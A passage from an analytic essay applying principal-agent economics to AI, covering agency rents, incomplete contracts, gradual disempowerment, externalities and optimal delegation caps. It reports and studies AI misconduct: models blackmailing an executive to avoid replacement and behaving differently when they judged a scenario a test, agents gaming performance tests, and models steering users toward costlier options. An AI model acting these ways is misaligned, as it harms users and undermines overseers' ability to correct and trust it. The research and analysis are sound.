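Carlier and Davidson also consider an older scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any person and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never intended. In an example they cite from a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Because the harm comes from the delegated task itself, the scenario does imply a huge loss from delegation.

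Most agency models can't represent this because the principal in them knows every action the agent could take. Suppose the agent in the bonus example has a third option besides working and shirking. At a cost of 2, it can produce something that always looks like success but does the principal 200 worth of damage. She hasn't thought of this, so she offers the usual bonus of 25. The agent can now earn 25 − 2 = 23 by causing the damage, compared with 10 by working. The bonus and the damage together leave her 225 worse off than if she had never assigned the task.

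A principal who knew about this option would offer no bonus, since any bonus would reward the damage more than honest work. The agent would then shirk and the principal would keep her 40, but she can protect herself by refusing bad deals only when she can foresee the danger.

However, the size of the loss depends on the damage of 200 assumed in the example. With damage of 2, she would have lost 27. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that economists may give such models little attention because anyone can write one in which the principal unknowingly rewards a disaster, and the conclusion is immediate. He added that nobody should take the literature to mean that such disasters can't happen.

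Carlier and Davidson doubt that more models of unawareness would help, because the dispute is about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, thinks designers can easily rule out harmful behaviour with simple terms in the objective. A modeller can assume he is right or wrong, but can't use the model to find out which. No one knows, either, which actions a model should include for a system much cleverer than its designers.

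Hanson found this dismissal arbitrary. He argued that real principals overlook things all the time, and that if this caused many agency problems, economists would have good reason to model it. In his view, people who think unawareness matters should either explain why AI is so different or write the models. He also noted that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions. In reply, the review's defenders accepted that the scenario requires unawareness on an unusual scale. They counted this against the scenario, but thought such unawareness followed fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

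Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful. The model above shows which of the principal's protections fails, but not how often it will fail, which is what he and his opponents disagree about.

### Principals less capable than their agents

Carlier and Davidson regard the lack of models with a weak principal and a more capable agent as the most serious difficulty. They searched extensively and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model this but mostly hadn't, because they had been asking other questions. For example, work on exploitative contracts usually has a sophisticated firm as the principal and an error-prone individual as the agent.

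One reader of the review noted that it doesn't describe how the authors searched, which makes it hard to know what they missed. Hanson had claimed in another discussion that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents exist, and that they don't show hugely larger rents. When a commenter asked for references, he linked to searches and three papers. The commenter reported that in all three, either only the agent was limited or both parties were equally limited.

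Economists have many models of principals who know less than their agents. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes the formal right to decide from effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. Giving an agent more effective control encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. This is close to the case of a human manager who approves whatever an AI system recommends. The less-informed principal in these models, however, usually knows what information she lacks and reasons perfectly about it. More information may not help a principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning.

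Carlier and Davidson's other major complaint is that results from agency models are brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can produce very different conclusions. They quote a textbook, *Contract Theory*, which says that economists have found very few general results about the best form of contract. The bonus example shows how sensitive rents can be. If p is the probability that a shirking agent succeeds anyway, the rent from inducing effort is

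10p / (0.8 − p).

The agency rent is zero when p is 0, 10 when p is 0.4, and 30 when p is 0.6. It makes little sense to ask how large AI agency rents will be without specifying the task.

Hanson replied that people can call any theory brittle or limited, and that thousands of critics already say this about economics. He also denied claiming that the literature is strong evidence against very high rents, since he had only put the burden of argument on the other side. Another commenter answered that the criticism is more damaging in some fields than in others, since physicists can send a probe to a distant planet while applied economics is largely guesswork.

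Hanson's reply works fairly well against the complaint about brittleness, because that complaint counts as much against predictions of huge rents as against predictions of modest ones. It works less well against the complaint about capability. If economists have hardly ever studied principals who are less capable than their agents, we can't use the modest rents they find to predict what happens as the gap in capability widens.

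### Contracts with gaps

A commenter on the review suggested that enforcement isn't really a problem with AI, because people will mostly delegate by programming an AI system's motives. On this view, the "contract" is whatever the system has been built to want, so the system will follow it. Carlier and Davidson replied that an agent's motives and the enforcement of its contract are separate parts of an agency model. Even a system that follows its programmed motives perfectly can still go wrong if those motives leave something out.

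Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such omissions to the gaps in human contracts. The ideal in economics is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts fall short of this for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each in the reward functions that developers use to train AI:

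- People can't think of every circumstance, and working through those they can think of takes effort.
- Courts can't verify some of the things that matter to the parties. Similarly, engineers don't know how to make a system learn some of the things that matter to them.
- People may leave a gap on purpose and expect to fill it when they know more. Developers do this when they plan to revise a reward later.
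- A party may hide information for strategic reasons. An advanced AI system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information in order to preserve it.

Reward functions will be incomplete even when developers are careful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker with the same contract, paid per box and told nothing about vases, would walk around it.

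The worker's real contract includes terms that nobody wrote down. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. These terms come from courts and social norms. Developers can't just add them to the reward, because the terms vary with the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system would need to predict what a community would condemn and give that condemnation negative weight when choosing what to do.

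Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, so predicting those norms now seems easier than getting AI agents to give them enough weight. The AI agents that broke contracts when it was convenient did so despite having information about what they had agreed to.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw more speculative lessons for AI that might resist correction. The terms of an old contract affect what an agent will demand to accept a new one, so people might have to compensate an AI system for giving up its original reward. A principal who can overrule an agent may discourage it from gathering information, so designers may face a trade-off between human oversight and the system's performance.

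This analysis suggests that ordinary agency relationships depend more on society than the bonus example implies. The principal gets decent work from a vague contract partly because of courts, employers and neighbours who aren't party to it. The gradual disempowerment argument also concerns those institutions. If they come to rely on AI, principals can't assume those institutions will keep compensating for what contracts leave out.

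### The six assumptions in government

In 2005, Gary Miller summarised political scientists' version of the standard principal-agent model as six assumptions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr apply them to AI in public administration in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They write that all six apply, but the details they give suggest that not all of them fully do.

| Assumption | With AI in government | Verdict |
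|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions affect the principal | AI systems review tax returns, process immigration applications and flag welfare fraud | Holds |
| The principal can't observe those actions and must judge by results | Even technically trained officials struggle to audit how a system reaches a decision | Holds in altered form |
| The agent is self-interested and may shirk | The system has no intentions, but biased data or badly specified objectives lead it away from the principal's goals | Holds in altered form |
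| A unified principal sets the terms | Policymakers and senior administrators choose the system and define its authority | Holds for one office, fails for the public |
| Both sides know the rules, and the agent is rational | The system optimises what its developers specified, but they can't always predict its behaviour in new situations | Partly fails |
| The principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer | The office depends on outside vendors, standard products and existing infrastructure | Often fails |

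The assumption about observation changes because an AI system's reasons can be hidden even when its actions are not. An office can record everything the system does, which it could hardly do with a human caseworker, and still not understand why the system rejected an application. The assumption about self-interest changes too, and this affects the remedy, because a bonus can correct a caseworker's laziness but not the biased data behind an AI system's decisions.

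Wuttke and colleagues treat the officials who choose an AI system as the principal, but they also describe the public as the ultimate principal, which lives with the consequences of that choice. Members of the public want different things and don't negotiate with vendors. It is therefore reasonable to assume a unified principal for an office buying software, but very doubtful for a whole society.

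In the standard model, a principal designs her contract by working out in advance how the agent will respond. If the agent is an AI system whose behaviour she can't predict, she can't know which contract is best, even if the system is perfectly rational.

The loss of bargaining power may have the largest consequences. Suppose an AI service does work worth 80 to an office whose own staff could do it for a net gain of 50. The office won't pay the vendor more than 30. If it then dismisses its staff and loses the ability to do the work, a vendor without competitors can charge up to 80. The office can lose up to 50 even though nobody has shirked or hidden anything. Economists can analyse this as ordinary market power, because a company gains rather than an AI system. But the office no longer has the alternative that kept the principal safe in the bonus example.

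Wuttke and colleagues connect this to earlier research on the competence-control dilemma. Principals look for capable agents, but an agent much more competent than its principal is hard to monitor or overrule. An AI system's early success may lead officials to use it more widely until they lose control, which Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success".

### Newer models of AI agents

Economists and computer scientists have begun to change these assumptions since Carlier and Davidson wrote, although *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes work on the challenges raised by AI agents as only beginning. Several of the new models still assume that the agent is no more capable than the principal. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, the principal knows how the world works while the agent misunderstands it. The principal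 gradually learns what the agent believes and designs the cheapest contract that will work given those beliefs.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to the situation Carlier and Davidson had in mind. It criticises classic models for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias, and treats both the AI system's alignment and its capability as uncertain. The principal then has to decide when alignment is good enough to delegate. Suppose, for example, that an AI system adds 30 units of value to a decision if it is aligned and does 200 units of damage if it isn't. If the probability of alignment is 90 percent, delegating gains 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 7 units on average, but at 85 percent it loses 4.5. The principal doesn't need to be as clever as the agent to do this calculation, but she needs a good estimate of the probability.

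*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is the closest match. Its designer doesn't know what the AI agents want, which actions they can carry out, or what they know about the world. The agents also take actions themselves, whereas in much of mechanism design they only report information to a decision-maker. The designer commits in advance to how actions will be rewarded, depending on what the agents report. The model doesn't require AI systems to have desires, since "preferences" can be read as shorthand for coherent behaviour. The model drops the all-knowing principal that Carlier and Davidson objected to, but the designer still writes the rules and controls the rewards.

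Other researchers question whether rewards work as the theory assumes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly an AI agent's behaviour responds to a contract instead of assuming the agent will choose the best response. It also criticises existing contract models for treating each service as a separate transaction, and proposes contracts for relationships that last weeks, in which an agent's memory and reputation carry over.

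Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, removes the principal's control while leaving her knowledge intact. Each firm gives an AI agent computing capacity A. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing the software its owner wanted. The owner knows what the agent is after but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

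m × profit(A − b) + f(b),

where f(b) is its score on the unauthorised task. Diversion by all firms together raises the probability q of a common loss, after which only a fraction ρ of output remains. The expected share of profit that survives is m = 1 − q + ρq.

Market prices partly restrain AI agents. When the agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents also value profit, they have less reason to divert even more.

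The common loss has the opposite effect because it reduces profits but not the agent's score. If a loss would destroy half of output and its probability rises from 10 to 40 percent, m falls from 0.95 to 0.8. Suppose another unit of useful work always adds 10 to profit and the score is 20 log(1 + b). The agent then diverts capacity until 10m = 20/(1 + b), so diversion rises from about 1.1 units to 1.5, which makes a loss even more likely. In Pinter's full model, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

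In this model, if every firm spends more on checking its AI agent, useful production and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly cancels the gain from better oversight. Moving some spending from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off.

Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply fairly little diversion, and common risk adds little to it, but losses can be much larger in adverse scenarios. Pinter presents this as exploratory, and a language model's guess about AI preferences is weak evidence of what they are. The restraint from wages also depends on firms still needing human workers alongside AI, so it would weaken if that need declined, as the gradual disempowerment argument supposes it will.

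## The view that gradual disempowerment is not an agency problem

Hanson and his critics disagree about how much a principal loses when an agent doesn't do what she wants. On a third view, the main danger has little to do with unfaithful agents, because people could lose their influence even if every AI system served its principal faithfully.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of their paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that individuals and institutions could bring about disempowerment just by following their local incentives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but he adds the assumption, not stated in the paper, that owners will give their AI systems more and more autonomy because those who insist on staying in control will lose to competitors who don't.

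### Faithful agents and a shared loss

Suppose everyone in a society belongs to one of 100 firms, and each firm can replace the people who make some decision, such as who gets a loan, with an AI system that decides exactly as the firm wants. The firm gains 3 from each replacement, but the society loses 5 in influence because people have one fewer place to object, bargain or refuse. That loss is spread evenly across all 100 firms, so each loses 0.05.

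If only one firm removes people, it nets 3 − 0.05 = 2.95. If all 100 do, each gains 3 but bears 100 × 0.05 = 5, for a net of −2. A firm that held out while the other 99 went ahead would net −4.95. Whatever the others do, a firm is 2.95 better off removing its people, so all 100 do it and end up worse off than when they started.

Every AI system in this case already keeps to its terms, so perfect enforcement would change nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms and a costly accident, by contrast, the danger came from AI agents that nobody could hold to their terms.

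In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate these two ways of going wrong. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences. A cooperation problem arises when agents get in each other's way even though each serves its own principal. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. Congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 if both choose the motorway and by 2 if both choose the coast road. If each car pursues exactly what its passenger wants, each does best by taking the motorway, whatever the other does. Both therefore take it, and each passenger gets 3. If one car had taken the coast road, the passengers would have averaged 4.

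Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games the principals' loss can be arbitrarily large even if every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable. Solving every agency problem therefore wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. The proof only establishes that such games exist, so we can't use it to estimate how large the loss from AI would be.

### The externality

Economists would call the loss in the 100-firm example an externality, a cost or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in it, such as factory smoke. A critic can therefore suspect Kulveit and colleagues of renaming a standard topic in public economics (the study of taxes, public goods and government policy) instead of agency theory. Hanson's challenge to explain why AI is different still needs an answer.

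Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out an externality with the same structure, except that firms lose customers instead of influence. A firm that automates a task saves s. The worker it lays off spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales, but with N firms in the industry only ℓ/N of that falls on the firm itself. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k. Away from the extremes of no automation and full automation, a firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

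(s − ℓ/N) / k,

while the share that would be best for all the firms together is

(s − ℓ) / k.

In their illustration, AI costs 30 percent of a wage, so a firm saves 70 percent of a wage on each task it automates, while the industry loses sales worth 35 percent of a wage. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for the firms collectively. A monopolist would automate the optimal amount for itself because it would bear all the lost sales.

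Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that most proposed remedies don't remove the excess automation. A voluntary agreement fails because each firm gains by breaking it. A universal basic income or a tax on capital income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. The remedy that works is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm its decision does to others. In the 100-firm example, the tax would be 4.95 per removal, and no firm would pay that to gain 2.95.

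This remedy is harder to apply to influence than to sales or smoke. Nobody knows what a unit of influence is worth, so nobody can calculate the tax. More importantly, people who lose influence over the state may be unable to get the tax passed, whereas a smoky factory doesn't usually make it harder for voters to tax smoke. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacing people. They also point out that a country restricting AI on its own may fall behind countries that don't, which puts governments in the same position as the 100 firms.

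Political economists know a milder version of this, in which an industry captures its regulator. The gradual disempowerment argument's best claim to being new is that the externality could weaken, at about the same time, every institution that might correct it.

### Personal AI representatives

One proposed remedy is to give everyone their own capable and loyal AI agent. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, but Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that they would help only marginally. States and corporations also pursue goals, and it would be strange if individuals got loyal AI systems while governments and AI companies did not.

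Kulveit imagines someone suing a large corporation. The corporation can already afford better lawyers, but humans do its thinking, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit it. If both sides relied on AI, he would expect the person's cheap model to lose to the corporation's stronger one, which would run on far more computing power.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined ability. A person with an ability of 1 wins against a corporation with an ability of 4 in 20 percent of cases. AI then makes the person 10 times as able and the corporation 100 times as able. Their abilities are now 10 and 400, so the person wins in 2.4 percent of cases. Her AI agent is perfectly loyal, so she has no agency problem, but she has lost most of her chance of winning.

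Kulveit also expects corporations to coordinate better, because a corporation can design its AI systems to share information and plans, while personal representatives serve people who want different things. He concludes that people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. The weak point in this argument is the inference from unequal ability to unequal results. Kulveit acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how differences in AI ability affect bargaining, and his group cut its experiments on the question to almost nothing for lack of funding.

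Supporters of AI representatives reply that people run organisations, and that those people would ask their own advisers whether an arrangement would disempower everybody. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* responds by citing climate change, on which governments have had detailed scientific advice and still haven't acted together on the scale required. Good advice may not be enough in the 100-firm example either, because a truthful adviser would tell each firm that they are all heading for −2 and that it should remove its people anyway. Advisers would help more if they could make an agreement between the firms easier to negotiate and enforce.

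### Humans who own the AI

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2020 review of the agency literature with Carlier, doubts that humans would lose their economic power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, he accepts that people would stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition between them may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything they earned above that.

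A small fraction of people would own most of this capital. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few humans rather than lost by all of them. He thinks some scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are coherent, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Income can also belong to somebody in name only. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for the monarch, who once had a large say in how it was spent and now has almost none. Another commenter objected that kings lost their powers through revolts and executions, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. A third commenter, defending the paper, said that someone who loses her savings can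 live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Capital can replace wages as income, but it leaves people with less to fall back on.

Redistribution could spread the income more widely, though Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also give the state economic leverage over the people it supports. Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns. Their yearly income would then depend less on the government's goodwill, although they would still need the government to protect their investments.

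Davidson also asked why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power when they could ask a truthful AI for advice. One commenter suggested that they might agree to it, since a leader could accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI do as it pleases with his domain. Each such deal would put pressure on his rivals to accept one too. Davidson thought this story involved misalignment, since the leader could have handed his domain to an AI that represented his interests.

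Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, and he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with such systems. Davidson tried to construct such a case. In it, developers know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery, so companies stop offering truthful systems and eventually believe their own flattering ones. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth.

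He also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned AI might decide better. Suppose that each removal in the 100-firm example also improves decisions, with a benefit of 3 to the society. The net harm from a removal then falls from 5 to 2, and if every firm goes ahead, each ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 instead of −2. The example therefore supports the gradual disempowerment argument only if the harm from lost influence exceeds the benefit of better decisions.

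If Davidson is right about who keeps power, AI systems will still have human principals, but most people won't be among them. Agency theory could describe the relationship between the few owners and their AI systems quite well, but it wouldn't cover what had happened to everyone else.

### Citizens as principals

States are supposed to act for their citizens, and firms for their shareholders. If AI makes a government less responsive to its citizens, an agency theorist can call this an agency problem in which the agent is the government, not the AI.

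When *How to Count AIs* considers whether its proposed AI-run companies would hasten gradual disempowerment, it relies on citizens' control over government. It argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

How much that power is worth depends on what citizens can do to a government that ignores them. Suppose a government would gain 6 by ignoring the public. Doing so would also make it 30 percentage points more likely to lose office, which it values at 10, so its expected loss from elections is 3. Strikes and other refusals to cooperate would add a loss of 5. The total loss of 8 is more than the gain of 6, so the government listens. If AI systems can do the strikers' work, the loss of 5 disappears, and the government is 3 better off ignoring the public. Kulveit and colleagues add that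 a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to ensure that its citizens are represented, although Mowshowitz doubts that this link is crucial.

This part of the argument can be restated as an agency problem with almost no loss. The citizens are the principal, and their agent stops serving them because they can no longer reward and dismiss it effectively. This fits well with how *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, which could happen while they still had formal authority.

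However, agency theory doesn't explain why the citizens lost their leverage. Strikes stopped working because thousands of employers each replaced their own staff, not because the citizens or the government chose that outcome. The explanation therefore still requires the externality.

Citizens also aren't a single principal. Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence one agent. The law has long dealt with conflicts among principals, and Kolt gives the example of a trustee, who may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot that helps several people with different preferences. The robot can't match everyone's preferences perfectly, so its designers face the problem of combining them into one decision, which is studied in social choice theory.

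Common agency doesn't have to end in deadlock. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) models several principals who each steer the same AI system towards their own objective, and proves that their competition leads to exactly one outcome. In that model, a user fixes the relative importance of the objectives beforehand, but in politics no one does, and each group's weight depends on the pressure it can apply.

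Suppose each of 100 citizens would give up 0.1 to get a certain policy, while one company would give up 6 to prevent it. Together the citizens would give up 10, more than the company. But each may leave the effort to the others, since her own 0.1 would hardly affect the outcome. The company then gets its way, and the government has responded faithfully to the pressure on it.

The need for human work has partly protected citizens from this problem by giving their interests some weight even if they never organised. Common agency can describe the loss of this implicit influence fairly well, as one group of principals losing weight it used to have automatically and having to organise to regain it.

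### Whether people would resist

Nobody in the 100-firm example resists. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) makes a similar criticism of gradual scenarios in general, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that these scenarios extend technical and economic trends without specifying social mechanisms, meaning the recurring processes through which people and institutions shape how a technology spreads. He says that in them feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

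Jedlička gives several precedents for opposition. English textile workers, the Luddites, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global, but Jedlička expects countries to diverge because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and China has tighter state control than the United States. He uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that expectations of very advanced AI will disrupt society enough to redirect AI development before such AI exists.

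A few months earlier, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) had proposed a mechanism in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to do the work themselves, and eventually to challenge the results. This mechanism is more specific, but each step still reinforces the one before, so Jedlička's objection also applies to it.

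Resistance can change the result of the 100-firm example. Suppose the firms decide one after another, and a firm that removes its people faces strikes, boycotts and fines that cost it 0.1 for every firm that has already removed its own. After 30 firms have done so, the next would lose 3, more than the 2.95 it would gain, so the process stops.

But people can put pressure on firms more easily while firms need them. Suppose, then, that the penalty also shrinks in proportion to the share of firms that still use people. After n removals it is

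0.1 × n × (100 − n)/100.

The penalty now peaks at 2.5, when half the firms have removed their people. It never reaches 2.95, so all 100 firms go ahead. If the public reacts 50% more strongly (0.15 instead of 0.1), the process stops at 27 firms.

Small differences in how early and how strongly people react can therefore decide the outcome. Jedlička is right that a scenario without resistance is incomplete, but his precedents don't show whether resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact often didn't last, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

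### Disloyal soldiers and changing preferences

Agency theory can lead to the wrong conclusion when an agent's disobedience protects somebody else. If a soldier refuses a ruler's order to fire on protesters, his refusal is an agency cost to the ruler, but it may save the protesters' lives.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to stay on reasonable terms with their security forces, and with the population those forces come from, because people can refuse orders. They expect governments to find AI attractive partly because, if successfully controlled, it wouldn't build its own power base or challenge authority out of conviction. An agency theorist who looked only at the ruler and the army would count the switch to AI as a fall in agency costs. The theorist would see the danger only by treating the public as the ruler's principal, and soldiers' ability to refuse orders as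 one of the public's safeguards.

The claims about culture are the hardest to restate in principal-agent terms, because measuring agency cost means taking the principal's wants as given. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that AI could change those wants. In the past, ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, harmful ideas can persist without a thriving human community.

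Davidson replies that humans with money would still decide which culture to pay for, and that others would copy the people who were visibly doing well. Kulveit answers that whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what consumers want. He points to anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who often have very little money but still influence US political debate. Davidson thinks this example applies less well to AI, because humans would own the systems producing the culture. Ownership may not help much if the owners are competing for attention, since they would profit from whatever holds it.

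If an AI system gradually persuades someone to want what it is best at supplying, and then supplies it, she gets exactly what she wants, so her agency cost is zero. We could say she has lost something only if we judged the result by what she wanted before, or by what is good for her, and agency theory offers no way to choose between those standards.

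## Agents with no pay, no stake and no option to leave

The bonus example depends on the agent wanting money and disliking effort. If effort costs the agent c instead of 10, the lowest workable bonus is 2.5c and the agent's rent is c. For an AI system that doesn't mind working, c is zero, so the bonus and the rent disappeared when such a system replaced the worker.

This removes shirking, but the principal also used the bonus to change what the agent did. Suppose an agent doesn't mind effort but would gain 10, by its own measure, from pursuing a different aim that harms the task as much as shirking did. Suppose also that it values each unit of pay at w. The principal then needs a bonus of at least 25/w to bring it back to the task. If w is 1, that is the old bonus of 25. If w is 0.5, she has to offer 50, which leaves her with 40, no more than she would get by offering nothing. If w is zero,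 the agent will pursue the other aim whatever bonus she offers.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from philosophy in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They think agency theory's vocabulary of authorised actions, reports and constraints transfers cleanly to AI agents, but not its assumption that the agent has interests of its own which the principal must align through incentives. They replace that assumption with misalignment and drift, meaning that a system may have inherited or developed dispositions that differ from what the principal wants.

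Developers use rewards in training, but these change an AI agent's dispositions, whereas a bonus gives an agent a reason to act differently without changing what it wants. The developer also does the training, while the principal is often just a customer.

### Whether AI systems act as if they had interests

In an early test, Phelps and Ranson gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task (*Of Models and Tin Men*, 2023). Both models overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the researchers changed who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to what its developer had trained into it. Both models are now obsolete, but GPT-4's rigidity is a useful example of an agent departing from its instructions with nothing to gain.

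The AI company Anthropic found behaviour closer to self-interest in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the source of the simulated blackmail that Rauba and colleagues rely on. In one scenario, a model that reads a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. In a variation, Opus 4 did so about 55 percent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and about 7 percent when it wrote that the situation was a test.

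To an economist, this would look like an agent protecting its position. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and a model trained on human fiction may have been continuing a familiar plot. The executive is in trouble under either explanation, but the difference matters for anyone who hopes to use incentives. An agent that wants to survive should respond to threats and promises in many situations, while a model continuing a plot may respond only where the plot fits. Malenfant's more recent results are similarly mixed. Some models followed the stated payoffs closely, while Fable 5 gave up points to protect its partner and then mostly stopped doing so when the set-up changed.

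*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) ran the shopping task on a much larger scale, with 325,000 experiments in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. The study used 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models could look these details up or infer them from emails. Every Alex had the same 200 options and made the same kinds of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago."

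Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to richer users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap for flights, at $198. On average, personal information raised the price of flights recommended to richer users by $85 and lowered it by $51 for poorer users.

Richer people may want better seats, so Priyanshu and colleagues don't treat this gap alone as harmful. They also tested the models with users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 showed the same failure, but with gaps of only about $20.

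These models received no commission from airlines. Priyanshu and colleagues measure how the models' recommendations change with a user's wealth, without assuming that the models have intentions or a utility function (a numerical ranking of what the agent wants). The users and inventories were artificial and each conversation had a single turn, so the results don't show how much real customers lose. But they suggest that an agent can be biased against its principal's stated wishes without earning anything from it.

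### Controlling an agent by limiting its choices

A principal who can't pay an agent for making the right choice can still limit which choices the agent may make. Holmström introduced the problem of setting these limits in 1977. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out which sets of permitted decisions are best under more general conditions and applied their results to regulating monopolies and designing legislative rules.

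Suppose a city office lets an AI system decide what share of a fund to spend on repairs. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the system knows θ, but it always prefers to spend 0.2 more than θ, and this difference is its bias. The office's loss is the squared difference between the share spent and θ, so large errors count much more than small ones.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives a compact statement of the general problem. The principal chooses a set D of permitted actions, and the agent then picks its favourite from that set. In this example, the office chooses D to minimise

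E[(a(θ) − θ)²],

where a(θ) is the permitted share closest to θ + 0.2.

If the office decides without the system, its best choice is to spend half the fund, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If it gives the system full discretion, the system always overspends by 0.2 and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. The office can do better still by letting the system choose any share up to 0.8. When θ is below 0.6, the system still overspends by 0.2, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the average loss. When θ is above 0.6, the system spends 0.8, which adds 0.005 and brings the total to 0.029.

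According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the best cap is the principal's favourite action, averaged over all the cases in which the cap binds. Here the cap binds when θ is between 0.6 and 1, so the best cap is the average of those values, 0.8.

When θ is 0.95, the cap prevents spending that both the office and the system would want. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the principal should keep the cap anyway, because the agent would choose higher actions too often if she allowed them. The best available rule may therefore occasionally produce an obviously bad result.

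The best cap falls as the bias grows:

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss if the office decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
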